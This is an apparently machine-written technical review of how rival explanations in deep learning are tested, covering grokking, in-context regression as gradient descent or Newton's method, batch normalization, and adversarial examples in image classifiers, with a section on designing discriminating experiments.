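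The rank settled 17,000 to 18,000 updates after the jump in test accuracy, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. Truong presents this as a correction to Yunis and colleagues, who reported that the drop in test loss at grokking happens at the same time as networks find low-rank solutions.

The delay shows that the final low rank did not cause the jump, but an earlier part of the fall in rank still could have. In separate runs with ordinary weight decay, 66% of the fall came before the jump in the network without attention and 87% in a transformer, but only 25% with LayerNorm, a standard component that recentres and rescales the signals inside a network. If a partial fall is enough to cause grokking, we would still need to explain why the necessary part varies so much.

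According to Truong, Sivasankar found that a measure of how well a network's frequencies are synchronised reached its later level about 1,700 updates before grokking, on average. Synchronisation could therefore be a cause of grokking, but its early timing isn't evidence that changing it would change test accuracy.

The audit corrected one of Truong's own readings, that the rank settles later when the weight norm is larger. For addition, the correlation fell from 0.95 with five norm settings to 0.29 with nine. For multiplication, it fell from 0.40 with four settings to 0.18 with seven. The final rank can also mislead. With weak weight decay, one network grokked at a rank of about 22 and stayed there for a while, then its rank fell to about 4 as its norm roughly doubled. Truong does not attribute a wrong conclusion to any particular published study.

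### Controls that change several causes at once

To show that a quantity causes generalisation, an experimenter has to change it, and the usual control in grokking experiments is weight decay. Consider a network with two layers and 400,000 weights, and suppose for simplicity that weight decay halves every initial weight. This halving changes at least four supposed causes of grokking:

- The weight norm is half as large.
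- The weights have moved from their starting point by half the initial norm. Lazy training requires them to stay close to it, so this will usually end the lazy stage.
- In the simplified model of DeMoss and colleagues, a weight whose largest permitted size halves can hold one bit less, so the network can hold 400,000 fewer bits.
- The logits are a quarter as large, because both layers shrink. A right answer whose logit led the others by 20 now leads by 5, well below the lead of about 17 at which 32-bit arithmetic starts to lose the wrong answers.

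If the network generalises, the result fits the weight-norm, lazy-to-rich, complexity and softmax accounts equally well. Repeating the experiment with stronger weight decay doesn't help distinguish them, because the change each account describes happens sooner.

Truong's runs suggest that weight decay does more than change the weight norm. When the norm was fixed, networks with larger norms ended with a lower rank. Under ordinary weight decay, stronger decay led to a higher final rank. The two trends agree in direction, since stronger decay usually means a smaller norm, but the two sets of runs did not fall on a single curve of final rank against final norm, so something other than the norm must affect the rank. In a transformer with a fixed norm, the embedding's final rank showed no clear relationship with the norm.

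Adding a single component can change several things at once. LayerNorm recentres the signals, rescales them and applies learned multipliers, in several places in the network. Truong suspected that the rescaling delayed the fall in rank, and tested this by adding only a rescaling of the embeddings to the transformer. Truong decided before the test to accept the explanation only if less than 40% of the fall in rank came before the jump in accuracy and the correlation between norm and rank after the jump was below −0.30. The correlation was −0.56, which alone would have seemed to confirm the explanation, but 90% of the fall came before the jump, so Truong rejected it.

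Comparisons between types of network have the same problem. Truong cites a study by Manir and Rupa in which grokking times for transformers and networks without attention differed by a factor of only 1.11 once their training settings matched. Manir and Rupa attribute the larger gaps in earlier work to differences in optimisation and regularisation.

### Proofs that a network could run an algorithm

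The proof that one attention layer can take a gradient step shows only that suitable weights exist. Akyürek and colleagues constructed a transformer that performs gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues similarly noted that it was unclear whether training would produce such weights.

Proofs of this kind can't decide between algorithms if each algorithm has one. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that a transformer can also run Newton's method. Newton's method for regression improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX by repeating

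M_new = 2M − M S M,

and then computes the weights as M Xᵀy. Their construction uses three layers to set up the calculation, one for each Newton step and five to read out the prediction. The proof also uses a different kind of attention from that of the networks they trained.

The transformer constructed in the proof differs from the trained networks. With twelve layers, it can run four steps of Newton's method, but the twelve-layer transformer that Fu and colleagues trained made predictions like those of Newton's method after about 21 steps. Each of the trained transformer's middle layers advanced its predictions by the equivalent of roughly three steps, while the construction runs at most one per layer. The proof shows that a transformer can run such an algorithm with a reasonable number of layers, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether they do.

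### Gradient descent against Newton's method

Fu and colleagues distinguished gradient descent from Newton's method by how fast each approaches the answer. Suppose the examples vary 100 times less along one direction than along another. The learning rate must be small enough not to overshoot along the high-variance direction, so each gradient step closes only about 1% of the remaining gap to the answer along the low-variance one. Gradient descent needs about 690 steps to reduce that gap to a thousandth of its original size. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction of the gap at each step, so a fraction of 0.99 becomes 0.98, then 0.96, then 0.92, and is below a thousandth after ten steps.

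The general rates depend on the condition number κ, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S, or roughly the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in the data. To reach an error of ε, the number of steps needed grows like

κ · log(1/ε) for gradient descent, and

log κ + log log(1/ε) for Newton's method.

If κ rises from 1 to 100, the first expression becomes 100 times as large, while the second increases by less than 5 (with natural logarithms).

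Fu and colleagues trained a twelve-layer transformer on noiseless regression problems with 20 input dimensions and up to 40 examples. They retrained the final readout at each layer to get that layer's prediction, then found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent gave errors most similar to the layer's. The similarity scores were too close to be decisive, at 0.991 for Newton's method and 0.957 for gradient descent (1 is a perfect match), partly because both algorithms end at the same least-squares solution. The step counts were more informative. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton steps, while the matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

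They then made the problem harder for gradient descent by giving half the directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1. They also chose new directions at random for every prompt. With fixed directions, the network could have learned to rescale the inputs during training, and plain gradient descent would then have worked well. The transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 steps, as it had with equal variances. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, far more than twelve layers could perform at one step each.

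This is strong evidence against one step of plain gradient descent per layer in these networks, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because BFGS, which also uses curvature information, matched the layers in a linear pattern too. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some method of this kind. Each layer's prediction came from a newly trained readout, so it shows what information the layer contains, which may be more than the later layers use.

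The gradient-descent explanation remained possible in a modified form. Von Oswald and colleagues had already needed to correct it to match their deeper networks. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse of S implicitly and converges as fast as a second-order method. The variant fits the results, but its convergence rate no longer differs from that of Newton's method, so this test can't separate the two explanations.

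### The number of training tasks

Fu and colleagues' test concerned the procedure. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested what the network computes. They trained transformers on a fixed set of M regression tasks, each with its own vector w drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The memorising estimate is an average of these M vectors, with each weighted by

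exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

while ridge regression allows any w.

The two estimates can be far apart. Suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt comes from a new task with w = 2. After one example with x = 1 and y = 2, the memorising estimate is 1.00 and the ridge estimate is 1.60. After ten such examples, the ridge estimate is 1.95, but the memorising estimate is still 1.00 because w = 1 is the closest training task to w = 2.

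The main experiment used eight input dimensions and up to 16 examples per prompt. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers closely matched the memorising estimate and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the batch size to provide more data for each task. For moderate numbers of tasks, up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, more data moved the network towards the memorising estimate. Above the threshold, more data moved it towards ridge regression, even though the memorising estimate gives the lowest possible training loss for any number of tasks.

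Raventós and colleagues also tested two alternative explanations. One was that the network remembers the training tasks imprecisely. They blurred the memorising estimate by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. The other was that the networks had not trained for long enough. Training a smaller transformer four times as long did not move the threshold.

The test works only for a certain range of M, the number of tasks. As M grows, the memorising estimate approaches ridge regression, and the two become hard to tell apart. With more input dimensions, they remain distinguishable up to a larger M. With about a million tasks, the transformers stayed close to ridge regression at 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, while the memorising estimate moved away from it as the number of dimensions grew.

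Raventós and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian distribution of tasks with a Laplace distribution, and the networks again learned the best estimator for the wider distribution. For Laplace tasks, that estimator isn't ridge regression, and a fixed number of plain gradient steps can't reproduce it exactly. If every label in a prompt doubles, the predictions of ridge regression and of gradient descent starting from zero also double, while those of the best Laplace estimator generally don't.

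Weight decay was a less useful control because increasing it over three orders of magnitude lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. So the lower threshold could reflect a stronger preference for simple solutions or a reduced ability to fit the training tasks. In the smaller transformer, increasing the width or depth raised the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues later found that wider networks memorise more, and their formula accounts for this with a weaker penalty on complexity.

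Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced the effect of the number of tasks but dispute its interpretation as non-Bayesian. The experiment distinguished between two priors, but not between Bayesian inference and the alternatives. It also doesn't show which procedure the network uses, because a network could reach the ridge estimate by gradient steps, Newton steps or some other route. Like the networks of Fu and colleagues, these transformers were trained only on regression prompts, unlike ordinary language models.

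## Designing an experiment that separates two explanations

An experiment can fail to separate two explanations because both predict the same result or because the intervention changes both supposed causes. Planning it in six steps catches most of these faults before anyone trains a network. Batch normalization, a standard component of image networks, is a good example because it had one widely accepted explanation until researchers tested it.

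Networks train on small groups of examples called batches. A batch normalization layer takes each unit's output, subtracts its average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another, β. Networks with such layers train faster and more reliably. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced the method in 2015, attributed this to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in later layers' inputs when training updates the earlier layers, which forces the later layers to readjust. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, proposed instead that normalization smooths the loss surface, so that the loss and its gradient change more gradually as the weights move.

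### Six steps from causal chain to verdict

The first step is to write each explanation as a chain of causes:

- Covariate shift: normalization → steadier inputs to each layer → less readjustment → faster training.
- Smoothness: normalization → smoother loss surface → each gradient stays accurate over a longer step → larger steps are safe → faster training.

The second step is to find the first link where the chains differ, which here is the immediate effect of normalization. Both chains start with normalization and end with faster training, so comparing networks with and without normalization can't separate the two explanations.

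The third step is to choose an intervention that changes only this link. Santurkar and colleagues kept the normalization and added random noise to its outputs, which made the next layer's inputs unsteady again. Removing normalization would not have isolated the link, because it takes away both the steady inputs and the smoothness. Noise might also roughen the loss surface, so a careful experimenter would measure smoothness in the noisy network too.

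The fourth step is to work out what effect each account predicts and how large it should be. If steady inputs produce the whole benefit, the noisy network should train no better than one without normalization. If smoothness produces it and survives the noise, the noisy network should train about as well as an ordinary normalized one. The size matters because the result may fall between these two. Normalization raised test accuracy only from 80% to 83% in this case, so if repeated runs vary by a point, you can't tell from test accuracy whether the noise removed a third of the benefit.

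The fifth step is to add a control that should train poorly. If the noisy network trains well, the noise may have been too weak to matter. Adding the same noise to a network without normalization checks this, since strong noise should impair training there.

The last step is to decide, before running the experiment, which results will count against which explanation. For example, if a noisy network keeps more than three quarters of the gain in training speed, that could count against covariate shift. If it keeps less than a quarter and the loss surface stayed smooth, that could count against smoothness. Anything in between would count against both as complete explanations. Truong's rescaling test in grokking networks needed both of its thresholds because the explanation passed one of them.

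### Necessity and sufficiency

A test of necessity removes the supposed cause and checks whether the effect disappears. A test of sufficiency supplies the supposed cause without the factors that usually accompany it and checks whether the effect appears. The noise experiment is a test of necessity because it takes away steady inputs and leaves the rest of batch normalization in place.

Neither test can replace the other. If the effect survives when a cause is removed, that cause isn't necessary, but it may still produce the effect elsewhere, just as a match can start a fire even though lightning can too. If the effect disappears, the cause may be only one of many things the effect needs. For example, deleting the output layer of a network that adds numbers stops it from adding, but the output layer doesn't explain how the network adds.

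Researchers often claim that X explains Y without saying whether they mean that X is necessary for Y, sufficient for it, or only contributes to it. An experiment can refute one of these claims without refuting the others, and much of the 2019 argument about adversarial examples was over which claim researchers were making.

### Where the predictions are furthest apart

In the 1960s and 1970s, statisticians worked on the fourth step for rival equations with numerical predictions. Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 fitting both equations to the existing data and running the next experiment where their predictions are furthest apart. In the earlier comparison of ten gradient steps with ridge regression, the predictions were furthest apart along the direction of variance 0.3, where the recovered shares of the best weight differed by more than 0.1.

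That choice assumes exactly ten steps. If nobody has fixed the number, a defender of gradient descent can say that the network takes 15 steps, which recovers 0.37 of the weight along this direction, against 0.38 for ridge regression. According to *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012), Atkinson and Fedorov introduced a criterion in 1975, called T-optimality, that allows for such adjustments. It chooses the conditions xᵢ, and the share wᵢ of measurements at each, that achieve

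max over designs of min over θ of Σᵢ wᵢ [f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ, θ)]²,

where f is the model that the experimenter provisionally takes as true and g is a rival with adjustable parameters θ. The rival gets its best possible fit, and the experimenter looks for conditions where even that fit is bad. With 15 steps, gradient descent recovers 0.79 of the weight along the direction of variance 1, while ridge regression recovers 0.67. Measuring both directions at once therefore catches the adjusted version.

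Atkinson and Fedorov's example compared a constant with a quadratic curve. Suppose the truth is y = x² for x between −1 and 1. Measuring only at the two extremes cannot separate the two models, because x² equals 1 at both and a constant fits perfectly. If half the measurements are at 0 and half at the extremes, the best-fitting constant is 0.5, which misses every point by 0.5, for a mean squared gap of 0.25. Spreading the measurements evenly over the interval gives a gap of about 0.09.

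Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, gave a sequential procedure for choosing among several proposed mechanisms. Their criterion uses Shannon information to measure how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about which mechanism is right. Settling which of two equally probable explanations is true takes one bit. An experiment that succeeds with probability 0.9 under one explanation and 0.8 under the other yields about 0.014 bits on average. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, it yields about 0.21 bits, about fifteen times as much, even though neither explanation predicts the outcome with certainty.

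These methods need numerical predictions, which many explanations in deep learning don't supply. Even a rough guess at the two numbers shows whether an experiment is worth running.

### Batch normalization after the noise test

Santurkar and colleagues trained three versions of VGG, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. One had no normalization, one had batch normalization, and one had batch normalization followed by noise whose distribution changed at every update. The noisy version trained almost as well as the one with batch normalization alone, and both did much better than the plain network. Yet the noisy network's layer inputs were less stable than the plain network's. Adding the same noise to the plain network prevented it from training.

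Batch normalization therefore doesn't need steady inputs to help, at least in this network. The control rules out the objection that the noise was too weak, but it is imperfect. The same amount of noise disturbs a unit more when its outputs are small, and only one of the two networks had standardised outputs. Each later normalization layer also rescales the disturbed signal, which may help the noisy network train. Normalization could still make a network tolerate shifting inputs, but the claim that it works by preventing the shift is much harder to defend.

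Santurkar and colleagues also tested the old account with a broader definition of the shift. For each layer, they computed the gradient before (G) and after (G′) the earlier layers were updated, and defined the shift as ‖G − G′‖. The shift was as large in normalized networks as in plain ones, or larger. In a 25-layer linear network, the plain version had almost no shift, while in the normalized version G and G′ were almost uncorrelated. The normalized version still trained far better than the plain one.

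For their own account, they moved the weights along the gradient and recorded how much the gradient changed. The normalized and plain networks differed by a factor of close to 100, especially early in training. They also proved a bound for a single normalized layer. With gradients taken with respect to the layer's outputs, and σ for the standard deviation of those outputs,

‖gradient with normalization‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖gradient without‖² − two terms that are never negative).

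If γ equals σ, normalization can only shrink the gradient. If γ is twice σ, the bound is four times looser and may allow a larger gradient. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, therefore describes a considerable reduction "in certain situations", such as when γ is smaller than σ.

Santurkar and colleagues measured smoothness but did not change it on its own, which is the weak point of the smoothness account. They came closest when they replaced batch normalization with three other ways of rescaling a layer's outputs. All three helped training about as much and smoothed the loss surface similarly, even though they shifted the layers' inputs more than in a plain network. This is further evidence against covariate shift, but all three are forms of normalization, so any other consequence of normalization would explain the result equally well. A proper test of whether smoothness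 is sufficient would smooth the surface by means unrelated to normalization and check whether training speeds up by the expected amount.

*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another account, for residual networks, in which shortcuts let the signal skip blocks of layers. On this account, normalization gives most blocks little weight at the start of training, so the network first learns through its shallower paths. Santurkar and colleagues left residual networks out because the shortcuts seem to bring benefits similar to normalization's and would confuse the comparison, so their account and this one may each be right about different networks. Kohler and colleagues offer another account, tracing a speed-up in some simple settings to training the length and direction of the weights separately.

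The noise test refuted one claim, that batch normalization helps by steadying the mean and variance of layer inputs. The smoothness explanation survived, and the number of explanations grew. All of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, and none of it measures how much of the benefit each surviving explanation accounts for.

### Adversarial examples as bugs or features

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. The usual attack follows the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels and keeps the total change below a fixed limit. Researchers had tended to treat these errors as aberrations caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples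 Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the class of ordinary images but that people can't see and a tiny change can reverse.

If adversarial examples are bugs, changing a dog image until a classifier labels it "cat" exploits a quirk of that classifier and adds no information about real cats or dogs. If they are features, the same change adds real evidence of cats. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such evidence is enough to train a classifier. They altered each training image until a classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class, so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

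They chose the new labels in two ways. In one set, they drew the labels at random, so an image's visible content was no guide to its label. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat, so the visible content consistently indicated a wrong answer. The table shows what each account implies for accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

| New labels | Expected accuracy if bugs | Expected accuracy if useful features | Result |
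|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 10% | Well above 10% | 63.3% |
| Fixed rule | Near 0%, because the network learns the wrong visible content | Well above 10% | 43.7% |

A network trained on the original images reached 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, networks reached 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

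The second row matters more than the first because the fixed rule controls for feature leakage. With random labels, the attack might leak a faint trace of the new class's visible features into the images, and a network could learn from that trace. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a simple classifier that could use only visible, robust features. After training on the random-label set, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images, so some of the 63.3% may come from leakage. After training on the fixed-rule set, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and another commentator, Preetum Nakkiran, were initially sceptical and that each independently reproduced the main result.

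In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) then looked for attacks that contain no useful features. He trained ten more networks on the same images and searched for changes that fooled the target network but not the other ten. These attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the standard attack. On a freshly trained network, they succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. A network trained on the mislabelled attack images scored 2.5% on ordinary images, compared with 23.7% when the standard attack was used. It had learned the visible content instead, and assigned 75.9% of ordinary images to the class that the relabelling rule implied.

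The standard attack gave a mixed result in Nakkiran's version too. With one way of limiting the size of the change, the network followed the hidden features more often than the visible ones (33.2% against 27.3%). With another, it followed the visible ones more often (40.4% against 23.7%). A network can learn something about ordinary images from non-robust features alone, but how strongly it relies on them when visible features are also present depends on the attack.

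Nakkiran also tested whether such features are necessary. He made images that were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can separate these images even when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.9. A standard network trained until it had memorised 10,000 of them, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image when each pixel could change by up to 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability here came from fitting the wrong labels.

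In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) listed "adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not intended to make. They argued that attacks can work by reversing useful features, so fixing bugs alone won't eliminate adversarial examples. This is a weaker claim than the original paper's title suggested. Nakkiran's attacks neither transferred to other networks nor taught a new network anything useful, which they said fit their claim that attacks transfer because networks share non-robust features. This is fair support, since they had already reported that the types of network that learned most from the mislabelled set were also the easiest to fool with transferred attacks.

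Experiments in 2019 refuted both the claim that adversarial examples are always aberrations and the claim that they never are. They supported two narrower claims, that some are aberrations and that some are not, by showing that each proposed cause is sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

### The superposition account since 2025

A third account has since come back. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which forces some features to share directions. If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction (of length 1), reading off feature j gives

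a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j),

and the sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so it stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the apparent strength of the target by 0.5.

Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it in both directions in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped markedly at one point, where features settled into opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

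In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction because they had no method for controlling superposition in real networks. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder (a small network that breaks activations into separate features) could reconstruct the network's activations. Reconstruction was better in networks trained to resist attacks. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but training against attacks changes many things about a network, and a simpler set of features would probably also be easier to reconstruct.

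One of the two accounts also explains the mislabelled-image result, by proposing that the attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. This proposal came six years after the result. Because both accounts now explain the result, the best-known experiment in the field can't be used to distinguish between them.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a cleaner test of sufficiency. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the right answer after every attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and they followed the direction that the interference formula predicts, with a cosine similarity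 of 0.92 to 0.97. When it had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5% to 98% of the time, depending on whether the networks had arranged their features alike.

In Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers, interference between classes predicted the pattern of successful attacks well when ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when there were ten dimensions (0.16). Both correlations were measured on successful attacks, so attacks still worked when the classes interfered little. Something else must have contributed, perhaps interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary, and they present it as a complement to the older explanations.

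*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Non-robust features, adversarial bugs and superposition can each make attacks succeed, so the useful question is how much each contributes in ordinary image classifiers. One test would be to repeat the mislabelled-image experiment on networks trained on the same images but with different amounts of superposition. If superposition produces most successful attacks, widening a narrow network should make them much rarer. If non-robust features produce most of them, attacks should stay common, and new networks trained on the mislabelled images should still learn to recognise ordinary ones.

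## What the tests between grokking explanations have ruled out

Most tests of grokking explanations examine whether a proposed cause is necessary, so they can show that grokking sometimes happens without that cause, but not that the cause never produces grokking.

### Random search

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training finds a general solution by luck. The networks learned sparse parities, in which the input is a string of n random bits and the answer depends on whether k of them, in positions the network has to discover, contain an odd or even number of ones. A wrong guess about the positions gives no hint about the right ones, so blind search is a plausible strategy. On small problems, training time grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, as does the time needed to try sets of k positions at random.

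The spread of training times was more informative than the average. Under random search, every guess is equally likely to succeed, so about 1% of runs should finish within the first hundredth of the average time. That would be about 10,000 of the million runs that Barak and colleagues timed, but they saw no successes near the start. Wider networks should also have trained faster in proportion to their width, since they hold more candidates, but training times levelled off as width increased. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the error stayed flat.

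In most of these experiments the networks received fresh examples at every step, so they had nothing to memorise and did not grok. Barak and colleagues produced grokking only in a smaller set of runs with limited data and weight decay. The random-search account concerns what happens after a network has fitted its training data, so these experiments test it only indirectly. Bertolotti and Cazzola slightly overstate the evidence when they treat this work as refuting the account. The measurements that Nanda and colleagues made during a grokking plateau bear more directly on it, but they come from one kind of network.

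### Training without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23, using squared error and plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose. This one run counts against the claims that grokking needs weight decay, a falling weight norm or, as the slingshot account implies, an adaptive optimiser. The run is unusual, though, because the network trained on 90% of the 529 pairs, leaving only 53 for testing, and networks with that much data usually generalise almost at once.

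Other groups had found the opposite. Nanda and colleagues' transformer and the networks of DeMoss and colleagues did not generalise without regularisation, and in the transformer the general mechanism apparently never even formed. Prieto and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these results, because their account blames rounding errors in the softmax for the failures. They replaced the exponential in the softmax with

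s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

Prieto and colleagues call their version of softmax StableMax. Suppose the right and wrong answers' logits are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. With StableMax, the right answer's logit must exceed the wrong answer's by about 8,000, instead of 17, before 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the wrong answer's term in the sum.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 40% of the table modulo 113, stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax. With StableMax it grokked without any regularisation, as did networks learning sparse parity and a subset of 200 handwritten digits. The weight norm increased substantially in all three cases. This setting is much closer to the standard one than Kumar and colleagues' table, so it is better evidence that grokking doesn't require weight decay or a falling norm.

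StableMax also changes the objective, because it rewards growing logits far less than the softmax does, so it can't show on its own that rounding was the problem. Changing the numerical precision leaves the objective alone, and Prieto and colleagues found that ordinary networks got further with 64-bit numbers and less far with 16-bit ones. They also deliberately set the gradients for the right answers to zero, which stopped generalisation in much the same way. Rounding errors can therefore stop a network from generalising. However, the network trained on 40% of the table still failed to generalise with 64-bit arithmetic, so the rounding explanation of that failure depends on the StableMax result.

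Bertolotti and Cazzola report that the networks in Golechha (2024) grokked even under negative regularisation, which does the opposite of weight decay and drives the weight norm up. They count this against the weight-norm, slingshot and lazy-to-rich accounts. It clearly counts against the weight-norm account, if the norm rose before the networks generalised. It is much less clear for the lazy-to-rich account, because enlarging the weights also moves them away from their starting point, which should help to end the lazy stage.

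Weight decay is not sufficient for grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) examines problems whose solution is sparse, meaning that most weights are zero. In these problems, weight decay alone does not lead to grokking, but a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values does, even from ordinary starting weights. To see why, suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the only training example requires θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ = 1. Among the weights that fit this example, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest Euclidean norm, which weight decay favors, but the true weights have the smallest sum of absolute values.

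### How much a failure to grok proves

A claim that something is necessary for grokking usually rests on runs that failed without it, and such failures are often unreliable evidence. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network of about 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs with no weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1, and none at 1.0. Weight decay can therefore make grokking much more likely in this setup, but it isn't necessary. Someone who trained only three networks without it would see no grokking about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and could easily conclude that weight decay was required.

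In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) varied depth, architecture, activation function and regularisation for addition modulo 97, training on 20% of the table. Two-layer networks grokked in four of five runs, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 updates. Four-layer networks failed in all five. Eight-layer networks grokked in three of five, but these also had shortcuts between layers, LayerNorm, twice the width and a limit on the size of each gradient, so depth was not the only difference.

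One result in the same study undermines its main claim about depth. With a higher learning rate, a quarter of the weight decay and twice the width, four-layer networks with the same activation function (GELU) grokked in five of five runs. Manir and Rupa think the earlier weight decay was too strong for these networks to memorise the training data. If so, the five failures are not evidence about the delay between memorising and generalising.

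Their finding that transformers grok almost as fast as networks without attention also needs careful interpretation. The paper describes the settings as matched, but the two types of network were trained with different optimisers and very different strengths of weight decay. Giving each type settings that suit it is a reasonable basis for comparison, but it does not isolate the effect of architecture.

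### Changing the scale of the output

Kumar and colleagues also tested what controls the length of the delay. They trained the function

α · [f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀)],

where f is the network and θ₀ its starting weights, and divided the learning rate by α² so that the output initially changed at the same speed for every α. On polynomial regression, increasing α, which keeps the network lazy for longer, lengthened the delay smoothly, and a small enough α removed it.

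Changing α also controlled grokking in settings where other groups had reported it. Liu and colleagues had induced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues removed it by reducing α while keeping the starting weights large. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, the delay vanished at α = 0.15. Raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 then brought it back.

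Kumar and colleagues conclude that the starting norm matters only because it makes a network lazy. The experiments with α are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In a simple two-layer network, multiplying the output by 4 has the same effect as doubling all the weights. A supporter of the weight-norm account could therefore argue that a larger α lowers w_c, the norm at which the network generalises best. The same starting norm w₀ would then be further above w_c, so the formula ln(w₀/w_c)/λ would also predict a longer delay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between the weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear, and these experiments don't settle it.

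Kumar and colleagues ran a better test, keeping the network and inputs fixed and changing only the labels. The network generalised immediately when its initial features suited the labels well, grokked when they suited them moderately badly, and never generalised when they suited them very badly. This pattern follows from an account based on how much the features have to change. The weight-norm account could fit it only by letting w_c depend on the labels, and it makes no prediction without a way to calculate that dependence.

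Kumar and colleagues call the transition from lazy to rich training a "sufficient but not necessary" mechanism because the one-layer transformer's loss soon departed from that of the lazy approximation, yet the network still grokked much later. In that network, α also changes the size of the logits that enter the softmax, so the softmax account may explain part of α's effect.

### Removing one direction from the gradient

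To test whether growing logits cause the delay, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that mostly scales up the weights. If g is the gradient and θ the weights, their method, ⊥Grad, uses

g − [(θ·g)/(θ·θ)] θ,

which is the part of g at right angles to θ. Networks trained with it generalised quickly, without the initial stage of overfitting. This shows that growth along the current weights contributes to the delay in their runs. It can't be the only possible cause, because Kumar and colleagues saw a delay with squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot. The projection also nearly stops the weight norm from growing, so it does not separate the effect of large logits from that of large weights.

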